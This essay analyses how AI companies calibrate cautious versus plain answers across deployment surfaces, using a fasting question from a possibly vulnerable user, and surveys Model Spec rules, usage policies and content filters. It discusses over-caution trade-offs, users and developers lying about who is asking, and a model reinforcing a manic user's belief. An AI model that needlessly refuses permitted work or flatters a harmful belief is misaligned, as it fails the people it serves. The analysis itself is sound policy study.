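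A model can sometimes skip the question because the user will correct a wrong guess. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares asking with acting and being corrected. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, it often calculated that asking would bring no extra benefit. That works for a misunderstood request, but once the man with the eating disorder has read a figure, a correction cannot undo that. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, so a company cannot rely on longer reasoning to make a model ask when it should.

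According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's current Model Spec calls for the model to check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, and to seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed.

### More than two replies

The simple rule compares one plain answer with one careful answer, but a company can choose from many replies. Suppose that adding a warning to the full answer makes it 0.1 units worse for other users and avoids 120 of the 200 units of harm. Leaving out the figure makes the answer 1 unit worse for them and avoids all 200. The plain answer is then best if p is below about 0.08%, the warning is best from there to about 1.1%, and leaving out the figure is best above that. Under the simple rule, programmers with bare API access got the plain answer because their p was 0.1%, but they should now get the warning.

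With more replies to choose from, a small error in p also matters less, because it moves the model to a slightly more or less cautious reply rather than from a full answer to a refusal. *PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes a finer scale for agents, with a risk score between 0 and 1 that accounts for the user's profile and past conversations. A company could assign a different reply to each range of the score.

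### Not knowing p

The company will rarely know p accurately, especially for bare API access. For a single decision, it should use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that p is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 6% because a companion app that uses no system message is sending much of the traffic. The average is 0.69%, which is above the threshold, so the careful answer is better even though p itself is most likely far below it.

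The company could do better still by finding out who uses the surface. In nine cases out of ten, it would learn that the plain answer was right and spare users a needlessly careful one. This research is therefore valuable, and its value grows with the number of people who ask.

### Severe and repeated harm

If a plain answer could contribute to a death, H may be far greater than 200. If H is 20,000, the threshold is about 0.005%, and both surfaces in the example are well above it. The surface then doesn't affect the decision, which is one reason for fixed rules about self-harm that apply everywhere.

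H should count only the expected harm that the careful answer prevents, so even a possible death adds little to H if the careful answer hardly changes the chance of it. Otherwise, the same reasoning could justify caution about almost anything, because someone could die after following advice about swimming or paracetamol. If the careful answer lowered a vulnerable user's risk of death by one in 100,000, and the company valued preventing a death at 10 million units, H would be only 100. The threshold would then be about 1%, higher than in the original example.

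The rule is harder to apply to long conversations. If the harm and the burden of careful answers on other users both grow in proportion to the number of exchanges, the threshold is the same for 20 exchanges as for one.

The threshold falls if each plain answer makes the next one more dangerous, as when a model agrees with a delusion and the user builds on it. If the harm grew by 10% with each reply, the average over 20 replies would be nearly three times the harm of the first, and the threshold would fall from about 0.5% to 0.17%. There is little evidence on how fast harm grows. Kempermann and colleagues rated single answers, and list long conversations and the memory features of chat apps as subjects for later research.

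### When users move to the laxer surface

A company's caution on one surface can change who uses another, because people who don't get an answer in one place can try elsewhere. The rule has so far left out this selection effect by treating p as fixed for each surface.

Suppose 100,000 people send the fasting question through the bare API, and 100 of them are vulnerable, so p is 0.1%. The consumer app then starts refusing to answer, and 500 vulnerable people switch to small apps that pass their messages to the API without a system message. Now 600 of the 100,500 people asking are vulnerable. This raises p to about 0.6%, above the 0.5% threshold, so the careful answer is now better, although nobody has changed the API.

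The size of the effect depends on who moves from the consumer app to the API. If the people who moved had the same 2% rate of vulnerability as the app's other users, nearly 36,000 of them would have to move to raise p on the API to 0.6%. But vulnerable people may well be overrepresented among those who leave, because someone looking for a target to starve towards has a stronger reason to keep trying than someone who was just curious.

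The move also makes caution on the consumer app less valuable. If a quarter of the app's vulnerable users get the plain answer elsewhere, the careful answer protects only the other three-quarters, so H falls from 200 to 150 and the threshold rises to about 0.66%. At 2%, the careful answer is still better on the app, but by less than the company thought.

If the company then makes the API just as cautious, people lose their reason to go there, p may fall back to 0.1%, and the plain answer looks right again. A company that sets each surface's caution based on last month's users could keep switching indefinitely. It should instead estimate who would use each surface under the policy it is considering, and who would leave for a competitor. Fewer people will leave if the careful answer is useful, which is another reason to reduce C before making the model refuse more often.

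### Can harm and inconvenience share a scale?

Some people will object that a relapse into an eating disorder and a healthy adult's annoyance are too different to measure in the same units. Doctors have the same difficulty when they weigh a preventive mastectomy against a risk of cancer.

But the formula needs only the ratio of H to C, and any policy implies limits on that ratio. Giving the careful answer when p is 2% makes sense only if H is more than 49 times C, and giving the plain answer when p is 0.1% makes sense only if H is less than 999 times C. A company that does both has accepted a ratio between 49 and 999, even if it never calculated one. It can ask clinicians and users whether they would withhold the figure from 49 healthy adults to keep it from one person with an eating disorder.

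This makes the judgement explicit, but people may still disagree about the ratio. A ratio of 10 would favour the plain answer on both surfaces, and a ratio of 5,000 would favour the careful answer on both. If reasonable people are that far apart, the formula cannot resolve their disagreement. Anyone who regards an adult's autonomy as a limit on what a company may do, rather than as another factor in C, would reject the trade-off at any ratio.

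### Who bears the cost

An average can also hide a large loss to a few people. Suppose that, among users who are not vulnerable, 95% lose 0.5 each from the careful answer, while the other 5%, perhaps people who fast for religious reasons or before surgery, lose 10.5 each. The average loss is still 1, but that 5% bears more than half of the total. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) discusses this as over-inclusion, one side of the problem with one-size-fits-all rules. The other is under-inclusion, where a rule misses people who need it. Kempermann and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety tests that assume an average user.

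A company can respond by calculating each group's gains and losses separately and limiting how much any one group may lose. It can give extra weight to harm to the worst-off. In the example, counting that harm double would raise H to 400 and lower the threshold to about 0.25%. It can also give people who lose a lot another way to get the plain answer, such as saying they are fasting before an operation.

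These measures help only if the company knows which groups there are and people are willing to say which one they belong to. The model still needs a default for someone who sends only the question. In the original example, giving the plain answer over bare API access spares 9,990 people a small loss and exposes ten to a harm 200 times as large. The total loss is smaller with the plain answer, but a company that chooses it should be able to explain why those ten should bear the risk.

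## How a model tells where it is deployed

A company can set a different default for each surface only if the model can identify which surface it is on. The model receives only a list of messages and cannot see the app or the person using it. It must infer from their text whether a question about how long someone can go without eating comes from a fifteen-year-old or a dietitian.

### What the model receives

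OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the list of messages a model receives. Each message has a role, which records where it came from. System messages come from OpenAI and developer messages come from the app's developer, though people often call both "system messages." User messages contain what people type, but developers also use them to pass in data, so a user message may not come from a person. Tool messages contain the results of tools such as web search. The model also receives its own earlier replies and, in some products, memories from past conversations.

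The application assigns the roles, so a user cannot gain a developer's authority by typing "message from the developer" above a question. Developers, however, can send any sequence of developer and user messages, along with replies the model never wrote, so they could have invented an entire hour-long chat with a dietitian.

Any of the text a model receives can contain clues about the deployment surface. A tool for searching patient records suggests a clinic, and a request for output in a fixed data format suggests that a program will read the answer. OpenAI advises developers to describe their tools well, partly because a model should behave differently on someone's own computer than in a disposable test environment.

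However, the model does not know whether an API product has an end user or how its messages relate to what that user sees. A clinic might show the model's replies straight to patients or have a nurse rewrite them first. Even in ChatGPT, the model may not see the whole conversation, because the app cuts very long ones, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. If the man with the eating disorder mentioned his relapse hundreds of messages ago, the model may no longer have that message, and he may not realise it.

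The dietitian poses a different problem when she pastes in her patient's words. OpenAI wants models to treat quoted text as information that carries no authority, and to work out where a quotation begins and ends if the user leaves out the quotation marks. But if she pastes only the patient's question, her message is identical to one she might write about herself.

### The chain of command

OpenAI wants its models to settle such uncertainty by following the chain of command, whose five levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. The models should not settle it by pursuing the good of humanity as they see it, because OpenAI says that goal is the company's own.

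To decide which instructions to follow, the model gathers all those in the Model Spec and the conversation. It drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction. If two instructions at the same level conflict, it follows the later one. It also sets aside instructions it suspects are mistaken. Tool results, quotations and its own earlier replies have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

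An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked the platform (OpenAI itself) first, then the developer, then the user. The October 2025 version divides OpenAI's rules into root and system levels. OpenAI can use a system message to change system-level rules but not root-level ones, so the same trained model can follow different rules in two products or for two age groups. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) later added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

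The levels that OpenAI gave to some of its rules in October 2025 show how much room each party has:

| Rule | Level | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Never encourage or enable self-harm | Root | Nobody |
| No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts | System | OpenAI |
| Give medical, legal and financial information without regulated advice, and add a disclaimer | Developer | OpenAI or the developer |
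| Be supportive in mental health discussions | User | OpenAI, the developer or the user |
| Ask clarifying questions when appropriate | Guideline | Any of them, or context alone |

A developer-level or user-level default stays in place until someone explicitly overrides it. If the clinic's developer message says only that the users are dietitians, that should be enough to change the model's tone or the number of questions it asks. On a strict reading, though, the model still includes the disclaimer on medical answers unless the developer also asks it not to.

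OpenAI puts its example of the user who wants to starve without others noticing under mental health support. In principle, a developer or even the user could turn off that supportive style. The root rule on self-harm would still apply if the context strongly suggested a credible risk to the user's safety, but the fasting question alone hardly does that. So the careful answer depends mostly on defaults that a developer or user can change.

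Developers can also tighten the rules. A developer could forbid the model from specifying how long to fast, and users could not lift the ban. OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it trusts that overly restrictive apps will be less competitive in an open market. That is plausible for a recipe app, but less so for an app that a clinic or school chooses for its patients or pupils.

Users can tighten the rules for themselves, but the restrictions are easy to undo. In a good week, the man with the eating disorder might tell ChatGPT never to give him numbers about food or fasting. If he asks for a number in a bad week, when he most needs that precaution, his new request overrides the old instruction. Both have the same rank, so the later one takes precedence, under the same rule that lets people change their minds.

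### Promises that cover only OpenAI's own apps

OpenAI makes further commitments that apply only to its consumer products. It promises that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and will be able to see the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It also says that customisation and personalisation will not override anything above guideline level, except to comply with the law.

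OpenAI encourages API developers and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow these principles, but does not require them to. An employee using a work account may therefore lack the same guarantees, even though the app looks familiar. A clinic could also limit its patient app to booking appointments, and a patient who asked it when fasting becomes dangerous would get no answer.

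OpenAI points out that people can always turn to its consumer products instead, but that helps only if they know that information is missing from the other app's answer. A root-level rule gives them some protection. It forbids the model to quietly apply a developer's instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has marked them confidential. In OpenAI's example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it cannot answer in miles and give the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, if a developer bars figures for fasting, the model should normally tell users that it cannot provide them.

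### What changed in October 2026

The 29 October 2026 version kept the ranking, and Mowshowitz found that it also kept the commitments for consumer products. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

The main addition to OpenAI's Model Spec for telling surfaces apart is a subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America, it explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand people's intentions and preferences. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, adds that the subsection also covers context from tools, and describes it as the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents.

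As Mowshowitz summarises the advice, the model should adjust to context and the user's history without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. Where possible, it should use what it knows without mentioning it, or mention it naturally.

Suppose ChatGPT has a memory that a user once had an eating disorder. That is a good reason to leave a number out of an answer about fasting, but not to bring up illness every time the user asks for a recipe. Using the memory without mentioning it also protects the user if someone else is looking at the screen. But if the reply doesn't show that the memory affected it, a user who recovered ten years ago can't tell that an outdated memory needs correcting.

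OpenAI also warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks "paternalism or worse". A model may point out consequences that the person has overlooked and help them reflect, for example before they send an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

This protects the man who asked for no numbers slightly more than the ranking does. If the model still has his earlier instruction, it can remind him of it and ask whether he has changed his mind, which gives him a moment to reconsider, although he can still say yes. If he also reveals that he has relapsed, the root rule on self-harm becomes much more relevant, and his consent cannot override it.

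Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The fasting question is difficult because the context often makes one reading more likely without ruling out the others. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. KIberblick observes that a company can therefore find out how well they follow it only by using them.

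Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's approach for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A developer can check OpenAI's ranking to see whether a clinic may drop a disclaimer. Anthropic's approach probably leaves more to the model's judgement, which could help when a developer has described a product badly but makes the result harder to predict. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. Because guidance differs between companies, the same system message may have a different effect when a developer switches to another company's model.

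### The fasting question in four settings

In the first case, the programmer sends the question with bare API access, and OpenAI has not inserted a system message, which it can do without her seeing it. The October 2025 guidance does not include an assumption that the sender is a programmer running a test, though that may be most likely. By default, the model should assume that it is in a live conversation unless the request calls for output that a program will read. It should also assume that the user has the goals of an average, reasonable person.

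OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example with the same uncertainty. Someone asks, with no other context, whether the tooth fairy is real. The approved reply avoids spoiling the belief without quite lying, since the user might be experimenting with the model or might be a parent with a child listening. One reply can suit both with almost no drawback. The closest equivalent for fasting is a general explanation of short fasts and their dangers, with the usual disclaimer because no developer has turned it off. Whether to include a number of hours still depends on the likely mix of users, which the Model Spec does not provide.

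In a general consumer app, the system message might say that the model is an assistant for the public. The user could be almost anyone, but the model can infer that a person is probably reading and that no professional will check the reply first. It therefore has more reason to leave out the figure or ask a question before answering.

Caution can also be justified when a user has not raised a topic before. When a user on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw, OpenAI's approved reply is written for a beginner because the user has not discussed chainsaws before. A first-time question about fasting deserves similar care, since the conversation does not show what the person has already tried. If OpenAI's system message gave the user's age group, that would probably be more informative than anything else in the conversation.

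Suppose a clinic's developer message describes its users as dietitians. A question phrased in the first person is then most likely about a patient, so the model should reply as it would to a professional. The model cannot check the login it is relying on, but the description still makes this reading much more likely than it would be in a public app. If the dietitian added that she had not eaten since Tuesday and felt better than she had in months, the model should respond to her as someone at risk, because the root rule on self-harm applies regardless of her profession.

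If a charity runs a chat service and its developer message warns that many users are in distress, the same eleven words start to look like a possible warning sign. In OpenAI's example of the user who asked where to buy a rope, the worrying details came from that user. Here the warning describes the charity's users in general, so it is weaker evidence about this one. It supports leaving out the figure and asking how the person has been eating, but it does not justify treating them as though they had described a crisis, since they might be a father asking before a sponsored fast at work.

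The charity could make its message more useful by telling the model what to do. "Users may be in distress" leaves the model to decide what to change. A user could not override an instruction such as "Do not give fasting times, and offer our helpline number", but it would also withhold the times from the father.

### Missing, false and outdated descriptions

All four readings depend on an accurate description of the surface. A developer may write nothing, or use boilerplate such as "You are a helpful assistant", which fits a companion chatbot as well as a coding tool and so gives almost no information about who is asking. The model should not assume that the product has ordinary users just because such a message is present, or that a programmer is running a test because it is absent. A small companion app may send no message at all.

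A short, specific description can help a lot. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer describes the product as a recipe app that offers culinary advice, which is enough for the model to decline a question about sports news. That description would not be enough for the fasting question, because people of any age cook. The developer would also need to say who the users are, how it has checked this, and whether a professional reads each reply before anyone acts on it.

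The description a model is given can also be false. OpenAI asks models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and accepts that some people will take advantage of this. Its models should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting. If a user says they own a shop, the models should list common methods to watch for, without detailed instructions, even though they cannot check that the shop exists. OpenAI regards lying to the model in this way as misuse by the user, and may take action against their account.

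In another example, the model should be less trusting. A 41-year-old father asks it to change his mind about a political candidate. The model should give him general arguments rather than ones tailored to his profile, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

Acting against an account makes little sense for the fasting question. If the man with the eating disorder pretends to be a dietitian, he puts himself at risk, and closing his account afterwards would not protect him.

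On a public app, a user's claim to be a dietitian may even be a warning sign. Suppose 10,000 people ask the fasting question and 200 of them are vulnerable, as in the earlier example. If 10 of those 200 say they are dietitians, and 50 real dietitians say so too, one in six of the people making the claim is vulnerable, compared with one in 50 of everyone who asks. If 1,000 real dietitians made the claim instead of 50, the share would be about 1% and the claim would be reassuring. The claim is therefore better evidence in a clinic's software than in a chat app.

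The shop owner example suggests a way to limit the damage when a user lies about their profession. The model can give a self-described dietitian what a professional needs, such as how to screen a patient and restart feeding, but leave out a specific number of hours that could become a target. This withholds the number from someone who lied to get it, with little loss to a real dietitian.

Developers can lie too. One who is tired of disclaimers could write that every user is a doctor. OpenAI tells its models to comply with developers' requests "without trying to police the truth" and relies on its usage policies to deal with developers who mislead people. The model should follow the developer's instructions over the user's, but that does not make the developer's description more likely to be true.

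The description may also be out of date. Suppose the clinic opens its tool to patients at home and nobody edits the message. The clinic's 20 dietitians ask five questions each a day, and 200 patients ask one each. Two-thirds of the questions now come from patients, but the message still describes all users as dietitians, so every patient who asks about fasting gets an answer meant for a professional.

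The chain of command does not solve this problem, because it resolves conflicts between instructions, and the instructions here may not conflict. A patient might write that her mother makes her finish her dinner, but in this tool a dietitian could easily have pasted that text from a case. The model may set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken, and OpenAI wants it to ask for clarification when it is unsure. But the developer is not in the conversation, so the model can ask only the patient.

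The model also handles each conversation separately, so it could not easily detect a change that anyone reading a month of the clinic's logs would spot at once. The clinic could prevent the error by sending the model one message for staff logins and another for patient logins, since the clinic's software already distinguishes the two.

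## What AI companies require of developers and business customers

The clinic runs the logins, so it can send the model different messages for staff and patients. The AI company that made the model has that kind of control only on its own app. On ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI provides parental controls, break reminders during long sessions, and local helpline numbers. A firm that built an app on the same model would have to create its own versions. AI companies therefore use contracts to pass some duties to developers and business customers.

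The main document is the usage policy, which sets out what customers must not do with a model and what they must do before using it in riskier cases. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Both apply to the companies' own apps and to products that other firms build. Businesses that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud must also follow Anthropic's rules (Cornelißen, *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, 2026).

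### Advice that a qualified person must check

Anthropic lists 11 high-risk areas, including medicine, law, finance and employment. A customer that uses Claude to give advice or make decisions about an individual in one of these areas must have a qualified person review the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it or anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and any licence the law requires for that work, and remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell the individual that AI was involved.

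In August 2025, Anthropic said that these duties applied when a model's output was consumer-facing, but not in dealings between businesses. Under the November 2026 policy, they apply when the output gives advice or helps make a decision about a specific person. A firm that uses Claude to rank job applicants therefore has both duties, even if no applicant sees what Claude wrote. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic says the duties themselves are the same as before. The new test suits mixed products such as the clinic's software better because it depends on who could be hurt rather than on who signed the contract.

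Anthropic exempts general information and wellness content, such as education about nutrition, from human review, so an app can explain short fasts to anyone without it. But if a patient with diabetes asks a clinic's app whether she can fast and how to change her insulin dose, the reply is medical advice about her, and a qualified person has to check it before she receives it.

This rule does not protect the man with the eating disorder. He mentions no illness, so a figure in hours would count as general information. If he explains why he is asking, a different rule applies, which bans using Claude to promote or facilitate eating disorders and covers requests for methods of restricting food. That rule gives Claude a reason to withhold the figure, but it also makes his request a possible breach of the policy. Anthropic says that running into an automatic block is not in itself a sign of a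 violation.

OpenAI bars customers from offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This is looser than Anthropic's rule, since a developer could argue that a doctor who approved the design but didn't read each reply was appropriately involved. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials, as some Character.AI characters did. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes automated actions in areas such as medicine, education and employment.

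Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March 2026, go further and prohibit using the API in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. The dietitian's clinic could not build its tool on this API even if she checked every answer. But Google also offers Gemini on its cloud platform, and these terms do not govern direct use of that platform, so the clinic might be able to get the same model under a different contract.

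### Products for people under 18

Google has an equally strict rule for minors. Developers must be adults, and they may not use the Gemini API in an app that is aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them. In the Google forum thread *Will there be relaxation of Age requirement of Gemini api?*, Mochio wanted to make school apps for pupils aged 14 to 18, and the reply pointed to the age requirement. The ban means small developers don't have to make apps safe for minors, which they might do badly, but it also excludes developers who would do it carefully.

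According to its *Child safety guidance for developers*, Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults but lets other organisations build products for minors on its API. Anthropic says these organisations should add safeguards, which may include age verification, content filters, monitoring and guidance for young users. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic may supply them with a child-safety system message, but it warns that such measures are not infallible.

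So the fifteen-year-old may not use Claude's own app, but she may use Claude in a homework app from a much smaller company. This makes sense if the homework app does less or has closer supervision, like a maths tutor that declines every other subject, but it makes little sense if she can chat about anything there.

The conditions are also less strict than the developer guidance suggests. The guidance describes the safeguards as required, but the page that lists them mostly uses "should" and "may". Anthropic says it will audit organisations periodically and may ask one with a high violation rate to adopt the safeguards. An organisation with few detected violations could probably leave out age checks without Anthropic objecting.

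OpenAI serves teenagers and lets developers do so too. Its usage policies prohibit exposing minors to graphic self-harm content, promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise to them, and shaming their bodies. If the algebra tutor gave its ninth-grader a fasting target, its developer could be violating these policies, although the same target might be acceptable in an app for adults.

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* adds that developers should filter content for age, monitor conversations and have a way to escalate dangerous ones. They should use age assurance where the law requires it or the product calls for it. Before processing personal data from children under 13, they must set up zero data retention. This protects the children's privacy but leaves OpenAI with less to examine if something goes wrong, so the developer's monitoring matters more.

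OpenAI also gives developers some of the tools, including gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies messages by whether they break a policy. The developer supplies the messages and the written policy, and the model shows the reasoning behind each decision. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains.

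OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made teen policies for the classifier. They cover violent content, sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. A developer can use them to filter messages as they arrive or to check old conversations. The developer decides how to handle a flagged message, for example by blocking it or switching to a careful answer.

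These policies mostly concern the content of individual messages, so a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night might never trigger one. The child-safety organisation everyone.ai, which advised OpenAI, wrote a separate policy on exclusivity and overreliance. OpenAI says the published set does not include all the policies and safeguards it uses internally.

### Filters that developers can weaken

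Some companies also run content filters, which score prompts and answers for harm and block those above a threshold. The Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They are off by default, and Google's *Safety settings* gives the model's inherent safety as the reason. Developers can switch them on and choose a threshold for each category, and Google may review apps with less restrictive settings. Nobody can turn off the core protections, which, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

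Customers on Google's cloud platform can set similar thresholds or choose "off". According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, they cannot change the filters that block child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information.

Microsoft, whose Azure cloud offers OpenAI's models, starts from a stricter default. It grades text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Unless the customer changes the settings, Microsoft blocks text graded medium or high in both prompts and answers. Every customer can move the threshold, but turning filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, and only "managed customers" may apply for full control. In late 2025, Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers, so a small charity could not have obtained full control even with good reasons.

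A charity might have good reasons to weaken these filters, because they assess the text without any information about the reader. The fasting question doesn't mention self-harm, so it would probably pass Microsoft's filter whoever sent it. A person who describes a crisis openly is more likely to be blocked. Elhanafy (2025), a developer writing on Microsoft's support forum, wanted an agent to recognise and respond to messages about self-harm. Even at the lowest level of blocking, the agent sometimes failed to follow its instructions or stopped before finishing. A filter that interrupts the conversation at that point blocks careful answers as well as dangerous ones. Weakening the filter may therefore better protect people who use a service in a crisis, provided that the model responds well without it.

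The table shows who can loosen some of the main protections.

| Company | Surface | Protection | Who may loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Own consumer apps | Adults only | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | All surfaces | Human review of high-risk advice | No customer, except for some decisions wholly in the person's favour |
| Anthropic | All surfaces | Real-time limits on some cybersecurity and life sciences work | Anthropic, for customers it has verified |
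| OpenAI | API | Default disclaimer on medical answers | Developer |
| OpenAI | Organisations' ChatGPT accounts | Extra commitments OpenAI makes to consumers | Administrator |
| OpenAI | All surfaces | Some usage policy restrictions | OpenAI, for approved partners |
| Google | Gemini API | No apps likely to attract under-18s | No developer |
| Google | Gemini API and Google Cloud | Adjustable content filters | Developer or business customer, with possible review on the Gemini API |
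| Microsoft | Azure | Filter thresholds | Any customer |
| Microsoft | Azure | Having filters on at all | Customers with Microsoft's approval |

Anthropic's two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and life sciences, mainly deal with whether a customer might harm others. Neither is designed to let a clinic show that its users can safely receive plain answers about fasting.

### What a school, clinic or employer can vouch for

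An institution that gives its own people access to a model can vouch for some facts about them. A school knows its pupils' ages from enrolment records, which are far more reliable than a birth date typed into a sign-up form. A clinic knows which of its staff are registered dietitians. An employer knows who its employees are and that nearly all of them are adults.

The case for a careful answer gets stronger if a school confirms that a user is fifteen, and weaker if a clinic confirms that a user is a dietitian.

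No institution can guarantee that a user is well. A dietitian's registration doesn't show whether she has had an eating disorder, and an employer usually doesn't know which of its staff are suicidal. A hospital may hold a patient's diagnosis, but it would have to decide to share that with the model. Even then, the record might be months old and wouldn't show that the patient relapsed last night. An institution also vouches only for the account, and someone else may be using it on a shared ward computer.

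An assurance from a clinic or an employer is a good reason to drop basic warnings and assume a professional purpose, but not to turn off the model's response to signs of crisis.

Institutions could try to find users in crisis themselves, but the contracts limit how they can do it. OpenAI bans inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools unless it is necessary for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic has a similar ban with the same two exceptions, but it applies in every setting. A school could probably scan its chatbot's conversations for suicide risk, but not rate each pupil's mood from day to day. It is less clear whether the school could look for early signs of an eating disorder, since a system that did so would flag many pupils who were only unhappy about their weight.

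### Monitoring and suspension

OpenAI used to check applications before they went live. According to the change log in its usage policies, in October 2022 it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would look for violations with automated and manual methods instead. This made it much easier to launch a product, but it meant OpenAI might not learn about a dangerous companion chatbot until people had started using it.

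Prior approval returned for one group on 20 November 2026, when OpenAI began requiring permission from businesses that let third parties use its models directly. Apps that only use a model to run their own features do not need it. The rule helps with the problem of unknown users, because an intermediary may pass on traffic from hundreds of developers OpenAI has never dealt with.

Microsoft monitors how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and answers and how severe it is. Microsoft says authorised employees may then read flagged content. For paid use of the Gemini API, Google logs prompts and responses for a limited time to detect violations. It also collects account information, authentication details and, in some cases, device identifiers and IP addresses. These can help Google find the customer responsible for a breach, but they may reveal little about the people using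 that customer's product, because a companion app with 50,000 users could look like one account.

Anthropic can now penalise developers when it only suspects a violation, whereas its 2025 policy provided for penalties if it learned of one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). It has also added warnings and limits to the existing options of throttling, suspending and closing an account. Acting on suspicion allows Anthropic to stop harm sooner, but it will also penalise some innocent developers, and the milder penalties reduce the damage from those mistakes.

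An AI company that looks for high violation rates can still miss serious harm. Suppose a companion app has a million conversations a month and handles 1,000 of them dangerously. Its rate is only one in 1,000, far below that of an app built to produce forbidden material. Many failures to protect a vulnerable user also break no rule. If an app gives the man with the eating disorder a general answer about fasting that includes a number of hours, the AI company may have no violation to act on.

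Suspension can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Like Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, cutting off a small companion app's API access could suddenly separate users from characters they depend on, and it would also affect adults. For an app like this, an AI company would often do better to limit new sign-ups or require a safer system message first, and to suspend access immediately only when continuing it is clearly worse.

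### When anyone can run the model

All of this works only if the AI company runs the model itself. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. A developer who does this needs no account, and the AI company has no logs to review and no access to withdraw. If Anthropic suspended a companion app, the app's owner could move it to an open-weight model and keep most of its users.

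OpenAI's classifier is itself an open-weight model. Its licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy it freely, so developers can put it in front of any company's chatbot. They can also rewrite the policy so that the classifier flags almost nothing, or remove the classifier. Publishing weights makes protection easier to add for developers who want it, but gives the AI company no way to impose it on the rest.

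### Who is able to carry the duty

AI companies often justify this division of labour by pointing to what developers know. Anthropic tells developers that they are "best positioned" to handle the risks of their own products because they control the design, the user base and the flow of content. OpenAI uses the same phrase. Much of this is true. Only the clinic knows that it has opened its tool to patients, and only the maker of the algebra tutor can decide whether pupils may ask about anything else. Developers also choose to enter these markets and earn money from them.

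Critics can reply that the contracts give the work to firms that may be unable to do it. OpenAI provides some evidence for this in the same announcement, where it says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, because this takes both subject expertise and deep knowledge of AI. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which also advised OpenAI, says in the announcement that developers are often "starting from scratch".

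Small developers also see too few serious cases to learn from. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% held for an app with 2,000 weekly users, about three would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If a detector caught two of the three, the developer would still know very little about how well it worked. OpenAI has more than a million such users a week, so it can test a detector properly. The people at risk also have little say, because the AI company decides whether to enforce its contract with the developer.

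Developers' knowledge of their users therefore justifies giving them only some of the duties. They should have to say who their users are, how they checked, and whether a professional reads the answers, since nobody else can. But building and testing a system that recognises a crisis takes data and expertise that the AI company has and a five-person firm does not. The AI company should supply that system switched on by default, and developers who want to remove it should have to explain why. Microsoft's filters come closest to this arrangement, although they can't detect whether a user is a dietitian or a fifteen-year-old.

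## Inferring vulnerability from conversations

Even a crisis detector that the AI company builds and turns on by default can only use text. When someone asks about fasting, any clue to who they are must come from what else they write, in the same conversation or in earlier ones.

### Signals of vulnerability

The man with the eating disorder might write that he relapsed last month. A direct statement like this is the clearest signal a model can get, and people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Their twenty categories of personal information cover much more than health, however. Even a direct statement can mislead, because the writer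 may be describing a sister or a character in a novel.

Wording and topic are weaker signals, but every conversation has them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock because they realised, after two sleepless nights, that they are invincible. This person mentions no illness and sounds happy, but a doctor would worry about mania. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might take the remark as playful and reinforce the idea by asking curious questions about it. A question about fasting is also a weak signal of vulnerability.

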